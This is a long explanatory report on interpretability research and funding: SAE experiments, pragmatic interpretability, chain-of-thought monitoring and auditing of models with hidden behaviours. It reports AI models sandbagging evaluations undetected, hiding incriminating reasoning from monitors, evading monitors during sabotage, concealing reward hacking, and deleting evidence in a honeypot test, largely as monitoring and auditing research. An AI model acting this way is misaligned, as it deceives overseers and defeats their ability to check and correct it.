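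Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in a second funding round, led by Menlo Ventures. The round came in April 2025, the same month as Amodei's essay, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* describes Anthropic's contribution as its first investment in another startup. Menlo's Deedy Das said Goodfire would help businesses understand, guide and control their AI systems. Amodei emphasised responsible development and called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

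Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relayed a report by The Information. That is 2% of the round, and no more than Schmidt Sciences offered for a single large project in its interpretability pilot. The investment shows that Anthropic was willing to support work outside the company, but gives little indication of how high a return it expected.

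Other investors then committed far more. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million round led by B Capital, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. The announcement's partial list of investors does not include Anthropic. The round was about as large as all the technical safety grants that MATS attributes to Coefficient Giving in 2025, but not all of it was for safety research. Goodfire sells help with designing and monitoring models and extracting scientific knowledge from them. It reports identifying a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by studying a biological model.

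Investors may also have been backing the people involved. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* attributes the firm's investment to "community & long-term conviction" and notes that Work-Bench had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had funded his previous company. This is a normal reason for a venture investment, but it makes the size of the round a poor guide to how well interpretability works.

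Goodfire's plans also partly conflict with Amodei's advice to keep interpretability separate from training. Goodfire says it used interpretability to train a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and that this halved the model's hallucinations. Customers may well pay for a model that makes up fewer facts. A developer might preserve an independent check by training on some signals and reserving others for testing, but it would have to show that training on the first group had not affected the second.

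The highest reported price for interpretability came from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. They did not agree on a sale because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

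The offer suggests that demand for interpretability rises after something goes wrong, but it does not show that Goodfire's methods could have explained the breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

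In October 2026, Cammarata argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

It is unclear whether this approach will work on leading models, which are much larger and have millions of neurons. If it does, interpretability could become considerably cheaper. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that the approach would give a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could still take part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with others.

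OpenAI eventually hired Goodfire, one of four outside organisations it signed agreements with in November 2026 to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro reports that Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training. OpenAI linked the assessments to commitments it had made under a White House accord, so it had political as well as technical reasons for them. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers.

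## How have Google DeepMind and OpenAI revised their interpretability work?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it reported that a much simpler method had outperformed them on a practical task, and it gave SAE research lower priority. By the end of 2025 it had also given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model.

OpenAI has explained its choices less fully than Google DeepMind has. Some of its researchers still pursue the goal that Google DeepMind's team dropped. But the company has checked its models' behavior mainly by reading the reasoning they write out, and in September 2026 it reported that this method was becoming less dependable.

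### Google DeepMind's aims in 2024

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do further basic science on them. Much of the work aimed to build better SAEs. For example, some of an SAE's features "die" during training, meaning they stop activating. The team found that a remedy Anthropic had recently proposed worked less well than the usual one, which is to reset the dead features. After the team adjusted Anthropic's remedy, the two worked about equally well.

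The team had trouble telling whether such improvements mattered, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. It tried to avoid this problem by using small artificial networks that were easier to understand. One kind was very hard to build without changing the algorithm it was supposed to carry out, and another was too simple to reveal much about language models.

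The team therefore fell back on measuring how accurately an SAE reconstructed a model's activations. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error would let people do with an SAE. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

### The harmful-intent experiment

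The team then tried a different kind of test, reasoning that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious problems, they should already make something new possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that they could score objectively, that mattered to people outside interpretability, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat model.

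A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak would trick the model into answering. The researchers wanted a classifier that would still work on prompts unlike those in its training data, as a monitor for a public chatbot would have to.

The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, kept 1,014 similar ones for checking, and built a separate test of 3,850 prompts from other sources. The training data used four jailbreaks to disguise prompts, and the test used two others. To make harmless prompts that looked dangerous, they took a harmful request and asked the model to do something innocent with the text. In training, the model might have to count the words in the request, while in the test it might have to repeat the request in capital letters.

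An ordinary linear probe could use all the activations at one layer of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, while the SAE-based probes could use only one feature, or at most 50. The team expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar prompts. A probe using all the activations might rely on an accident of the training data, such as punctuation, while one limited to a few meaningful features should match the concept more closely.

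The team scored the linear probe by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| What the probe could use | Prompts like the training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at one layer | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though the best feature came close in some cases |
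| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |

The team checked whether it had used unsuitable SAEs. It had trained them on general text, so it trained them further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. It also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

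The size of the gap is less clear than its direction. Smith and colleagues call the multi-feature probes "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar prompts in their summary, but in their detailed results they report a generally small gap once a probe could use five or more features. The linear probe also scored so close to 1 that the experiment could show SAEs doing worse but not meaningfully better.

SAE features did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods, which was slightly unfair to the SAEs because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the formatting. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

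The experiment also tested probes, which need much less compute than SAEs. The team was surprised by how well they detected something as complex as harmful intent, and expected that developers could already use them to monitor models with little compute. Google DeepMind has since developed probes for its production models.

### Why the team gave SAEs lower priority

Nanda discussed the decision online with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Nanda said that this experiment alone had not changed his mind so drastically, and that members of his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).

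SAEs also had technical problems, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a narrower one already covers the case. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" if another feature represents snakes. Someone who relied on the general feature would miss those cases without knowing it.

Finally, most of the successes on practical tasks seemed niche or contrived to Nanda. Smith and colleagues gave the example of detecting whether text is a regular expression, a pattern programmers use to search text. They didn't think any individual failure should count for much, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But they thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat their baselines.

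Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment in SAEs made the most sense when it seemed that SAEs might transform everything else researchers wanted to do with interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, they speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested. This is a judgement about marginal returns, but they did not estimate how much the field was spending or how much it should spend.

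Google DeepMind's team would reconsider working on SAEs if it found an important and tractable direction, or if other researchers made significant progress on the core problems. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute, which could make SAEs worth using even if they never uncover a model's true concepts.

### Was it a fair test?

Marks argued that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He thought that even an SAE that completely broke a model's activations into clear concepts might not produce a better classifier, because there was no strong reason to expect classifiers that use few concepts to generalise better. He preferred to let people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use.

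Marks and his colleagues had used interpretability to remove unwanted reasoning from a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Gender was correlated with profession in the training data, so the classifier relied on gender. They identified the features related to gender and removed them, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in problems like this, where developers have no data that isolates the unwanted reasoning. He attributed only about 35% of the value to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

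Marks's example became somewhat less convincing when a much simpler method, deleting gendered words, also worked well. He accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expects interpretability to have an advantage on harder versions. Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting suitable data as interpretability would require. The two disagreed about the marginal return on interpretability, but neither estimated the costs.

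Marks also drew a broader conclusion from the failures than the team had, arguing that when an obvious method from outside interpretability beats SAEs, people should think less of interpretability as a whole. He counts a linear probe as outside interpretability if its user never examines what it has found. By that standard, the March 2025 result was a defeat for interpretability. Someone who counts every white-box technique as interpretability could call it a success, though the distinction matters little to a company that needs a monitor.

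Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so the result still counted against SAEs. He would have been content if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. He agreed that his team could choose better tasks, and he thought most good uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

Later evidence mostly supports that view. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress: the model's recognition that it was being tested. SAEs did not beat a steering method that used only one pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda (2025) outlines this method in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It subtracts the activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from those for a prompt about being in a test, then steers the model against the difference. A year earlier, his team would have predicted that SAEs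 would make this kind of steering easier.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites an exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although they did worse when all the data was in English.

SAEs have a better record when researchers don't know what they are looking for. They revealed features that seem to activate only when a model knows facts about the person or thing mentioned. Steering with these features could make a model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked a simple question. But other methods can also work for discovery. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an auditing game where Anthropic's researchers had hidden a goal in a model. Other researchers have tested SAEs against random baselines.

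### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team applied what it had learned from SAEs to all of its work in December 2025, about eight months after Amodei announced Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. The team had been disappointed by progress, including its own, towards completely reverse-engineering models, and no longer thought that interpretability needed to achieve this. Wiblin says that Nanda's more modest hope in July 2025 was to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other safety techniques to fill in the gaps.

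The team wants its work to help prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Researchers can't directly check whether they are succeeding because AGI doesn't exist yet, so the team first chooses an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

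To choose a proxy task, researchers ask whether success on it would make them believe they had moved closer to the North Star. If not, they should find another task. They also have to watch for ways to do well on the task without making progress. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely.

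Proxy tasks can also test whether researchers understand a model's behavior. In a project the team supervised through MATS, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The researchers suspected that the base model could already do this but didn't do so at the right times. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supported their explanation.

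Google DeepMind's team tries simple methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning. These are quicker to try, so researchers learn more in the same time. Complicated methods have more settings to adjust and more room for bugs, and developers are less likely to use them in products. The team still wants people to invent new methods, but only after the standard ones have failed on a task that matters. Open Philanthropy also insisted on strong baselines in its 2025 call for proposals, but Google DeepMind's team starts with them, so a project may end before anyone builds a white-box technique.

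Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit, ideally two weeks. They should start with something likely to be useful, such as real examples of a model behaving badly, and then look for a task that confirms their findings. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. The team holds work on toy models to a higher standard because toy models' quirks may not carry over to large models.

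Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely, and the Google DeepMind team says it does so unusually well. Lindsey's researchers began one project by asking what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. They explored for a month or two without a precise goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. This gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's researchers can relax its rules because they have excellent judgement and, unlike most academics, early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover.

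The team bases its advice to the rest of the field on a judgment about where an additional researcher would be most useful. It accepts that some people should pursue basic science, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. It also wants research to produce useful results within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five years in case AGI arrives that soon. However, it admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering has too many researchers. This weakens the case for moving people out of that work, since the case depends partly on how many are already doing it.

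### The defence of full reverse-engineering

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was sceptical of the team's whole way of choosing projects. Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by its expected benefits within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could also substantially reduce the risks from AI.

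Newton and Darwin are successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often curiosity leads nowhere. But Ngo's objection does identify a drawback of the two-week limit, which would probably end a project that needs two years to produce anything testable. The team says it can adjust the limit for inherently slower research, and it allows researchers to continue if they consciously decide to.

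Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that he was speaking only for himself. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading, whereas a proper debugger lets a programmer see many wrong assumptions at once.

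Gao also expects AGI to differ a lot from current models. Someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to predict when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic techniques will definitely fail eventually, and that their users are hoping they will last long enough.

Gao disagrees that ambitious interpretability research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with those their explanation predicts and test whether the model still performs well. They can also remove everything outside the part of the network that supposedly produces a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure.

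Gao's tests are a much better way to judge an explanation than whether it sounds plausible. But Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, and an explanation could pass all of Gao's tests without making any model safer. One critic replied to Gao that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that any weaker goal would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability.

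*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the practice of comparing interpretability methods with black-box baselines. It argues that looking inside a model takes extra work that black-box methods avoid, so the projects that survive are those that beat a score rather than those that produce understanding. The comparison is fair for a funder or developer who only wants a working tool, because the extra work is real. The objection is stronger for one who wants scientific understanding, since a baseline that provides none is not really a competitor.

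*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a third approach, training AI assistants to do the interpreting. An assistant might learn to predict a model's behaviour from the model's activations, but be required to express what it finds as a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The attraction for a funder is that developers could improve the assistant with more data and computing power. If that works, progress in interpretability would be easier to buy and would depend less on a small number of skilled researchers.

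### Google DeepMind's work since the change

Three weeks after announcing its new approach, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. The release fits its earlier promise to keep using SAEs as a tool. SAEs are expensive to train, but outside researchers can use already trained ones at little extra cost.

In 2026 the team began publishing as the Language Model Interpretability team, dropping "mechanistic" from its name. A research update listed by team member Josh Engels describes its subject as interpretability "and adjacent areas". The team's work includes very simple AI agents that reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. Engels has also written about getting a general picture of how a model behaves during training, testing or use, to discover new behaviours and their causes. Much of this can be done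 by studying a model's outputs.

In another experiment, the team further trained Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, in keeping with its preference for studying current systems over toy ones. The team believes the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising than the old one. However, it does not appear to have published a comparison of what the two have achieved for the same effort, so this remains the team's judgement of its own change.

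### OpenAI from Superalignment to sparse circuits

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. The grants covered several topics, including interpretability, but OpenAI did not say how much of the money would go to interpretability.

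OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left the company. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Because interpretability was only part of the team's work, the dissolution is weak evidence of how OpenAI rated interpretability compared with other safety research.

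The following month, OpenAI published a study co-written by some of the team's former members. The researchers had trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE had left out much of what made GPT-4 capable. Google DeepMind's team later also had trouble deciding what such an error meant in practice.

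By 2025, OpenAI's researchers were also trying to train models that are easier to understand. In their sparse-circuits work, they forced most of the connection weights in a small language model to be zero, so each part interacted with only a few others. They then looked for a circuit, the small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour.

Gao compares the results with a well-known 2022 study that found a circuit that helps a model choose the right name to complete a sentence. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. In the sparse models, Gao and his colleagues can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A researcher can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

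The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the 2022 study explained an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be simple. Gao acknowledges this, but guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He thinks the method could eventually produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He doesn't expect it to work on the largest models, but hopes that patterns found in small models will help researchers understand bigger ones.

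This work is close to the research on more transparent architectures that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund in 2025, but OpenAI was willing to pay for it. The company may see it as a long-term bet, though this is an inference from the personal views of one employee, Gao, who describes ambitious interpretability that way. OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it chose this work over other uses of the same researchers.

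### Reading a model's reasoning instead

Chain-of-thought monitoring, like interpretability, is meant to reveal what a model intends as well as what it does. It is usually much easier because a person or another AI model can read the written reasoning without a probe or a list of features.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. The design of today's language models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they have trouble leaving information out even when told to. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, also lists threats to the method. A model's reasoning could drift away from readable English, or training could directly or indirectly teach the model to make its reasoning look better. Developers could also build models that do more of their reasoning in activations.

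Support for chain-of-thought monitoring extends well beyond OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends more research on the method but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Its authors include Nanda, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

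In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment techniques work. This approach depends on OpenAI rewarding a model for the results of its reasoning while trying not to judge the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look acceptable.

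Pachocki's account is good evidence that OpenAI put chain-of-thought monitoring first, but not that interpretability lost funding as a result. OpenAI has not published its budgets for either, and Pachocki doesn't say he weighed them against each other. A cut would be plausible, because the two compete for some of the same staff and computing power, and it would make sense for a company with a cheap, working method to spend less on an expensive one that might not work.

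He compares the study of models to neuroscience, in which researchers find small mechanisms but can't fully explain the whole. This suggests he doesn't expect complete reverse-engineering soon, which would be another reason to rely on written reasoning. The link to spending is again an inference.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

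These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

It also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if the flagging system relied heavily on reading Astra's reasoning, because Astra is better at keeping incriminating information out of its reasoning.

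Pachocki gives several reasons for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. He thinks OpenAI may be able to improve matters, but expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress overall.

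OpenAI concluded that it was important to develop ways of auditing a model's alignment beyond examining its chain of thought, and repeated this in Astra's system card. It did not name interpretability as one such method. Pachocki sees great value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with activation monitoring, and in training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. These methods are much closer to Google DeepMind's probes than to the full understanding that Gao wants.

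OpenAI already uses activations for a narrower purpose. *Path to Astra* reports that for GPT-5.6 the company added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect attempts to misuse it for cyberattacks. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire in summer 2026, and the agreement that followed in November, also suggest growing interest in model internals. The decline in chain-of-thought monitoring may explain only part of this interest, because the security breaches that summer and the White House accord gave OpenAI other reasons for it.

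The decline raises the return on white-box methods only if they detect what chain-of-thought monitoring now misses. To find out, OpenAI would need to test these methods on the cases where Astra evaded its monitors, and it has not reported doing so.

The need for interpretability could grow if developers change how models reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes a word. Several safety experts told the magazine they were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

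If a model reasoned entirely in its activations, researchers could not simply read its written reasoning instead of using interpretability. Google DeepMind's team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but in December 2025 it thought too little was known about what they would look like for researchers to study the problem productively.

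## Does interpretability find problems that cheaper methods miss?

In a 2026 comparison on 56 models with planted problems, the best black-box tools found more problems than any white-box tool. Developers' reports on real models are harder to score because nobody knows how many problems those models had. These reports suggest that interpretability has mostly helped to explain behaviour that people had already noticed, though it has also revealed cases where a model represented its situation as a possible test but didn't mention this in its output. The clearest measured benefit is that detecting misuse takes less computation with linear probes, which a developer can use without understanding the model.

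### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to "reward hack", or exploit flaws in how its answers are scored, and the researchers had then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Three of the four teams found the objective, and Amodei was encouraged that some teams used interpretability tools, but this result can't show how much the tools contributed. With so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%. A team that found the objective with help from interpretability might have found it anyway, for example by searching the training data, which Marks called a good baseline.

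The study also used two methods that don't require access to activations. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other gives it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Either can reveal information that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

To measure what interpretability adds, researchers would have to run the same investigation many times, with and without it. Human investigators can't do that because they remember the answer. Anthropic's researchers later made the test repeatable by having AI agents investigate the same model. The test is still narrow, though, because it has only one planted objective. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, in which black-box methods had very little success, was more favourable to white-box methods, so the choice of planted problem may matter a great deal.

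### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a much larger test. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, varying whether the model learned it from documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and how strongly they trained the model not to confess.

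An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or nearly 900 per tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
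|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many different prompts, runs them all on the target, and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the same black-box tools were no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

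The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders (SAEs), two kinds of steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens translates activations partway through a model into the words they favour, and an activation oracle is an AI model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models often admitted to bad behaviours they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

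White-box tools did best on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from conversations. On models that received the stronger training against confessing, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

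This is discouraging for funders who want interpretability to work on models that conceal things well. But black-box tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

Averages can hide cases where a tool helps a lot. On one of the models that were sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, the agent identified the scepticism in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAEs it succeeded in eight, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped there, but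 getting the model to write the user's next message exposed the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

The agent was responsible for some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAEs gave the agent a good clue by revealing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but it asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. It also failed to make good use of black-box evidence. A more capable investigator might get more out of either kind of tool, so the ranking of the tools may change.

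The experiment does not measure how many more problems a developer with good black-box tools would find by adding interpretability, because the agent never had a white-box tool and one of the strongest black-box tools together. In the regulation example, interpretability could have added little because black-box tools already succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, but it might add more for other behaviours. The comparison also leaves out the costs of running the helper model and training the SAEs.

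The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. They cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after such training. The agent identified what the training was about significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, so they could make a similar comparison before releasing a new one, though the changes from ordinary training would be much harder to read.

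### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's researchers made that kind of comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They already had reason to suspect that the model was recognising tests, because its replies often mentioned being tested. Fortune (2025) quotes one reply to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a company is about to scan for evidence of the model's misconduct, and the model can delete that evidence first. In over 80% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test, and it never misbehaved. These results did not show whether it behaved well because it recognised the test.

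The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that some SAE features had become more active on the honeypot prompts, including one labeled "fake or suspicious content". They steered the model against 14 directions that seemed related to tests or fiction, ten from SAEs and four from pairs of contrasting prompts. Steering against each of the 14 made the model voice suspicion less often. For some directions, it also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of cases.

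Strong steering in any direction can make a model behave oddly, so the researchers also steered against ten randomly chosen SAE features. This produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered. In one case, the model had refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test. When the researchers steered against its recognition of tests, it deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that an unspoken suspicion of being tested may have influenced the original answer, but acknowledges that the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning instead.

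The 8–9% figure is rough because it is the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts. Anthropic notes that it is below the 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4, but a difference of two or three prompts could easily be chance. The other tests are more reassuring. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero.

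Logit diff amplification, which does not use activations, provided part of the same evidence. It exaggerates the differences between two models' output probabilities, which can bring out rare behaviour. When the researchers applied it to the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the model voiced suspicion more often and earlier in its answers. The steering experiment's main contribution was an estimate of what the model would do without the suspicion, which logit diff amplification does not provide.

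Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 to be very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet released. It concluded that developers needed more realistic tests, and recommended white-box audits as a standard part of pre-release safety testing. It did change what it reported about another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by not publishing full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. Anthropic could have made this decision without interpretability, by reading the model's answers.

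Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the result was harder to interpret. A post by thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's report that the steered model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. Opus 4.6 may be more helpful to people with bad intentions than ordinary tests suggest. Or it may use its suspicion of tests to recognise misuse, in which case it would also refuse outside a test. The blogger thought finding out which is true should not be very difficult. Until someone does, Anthropic can't tell from this result whether the model needs fixing.

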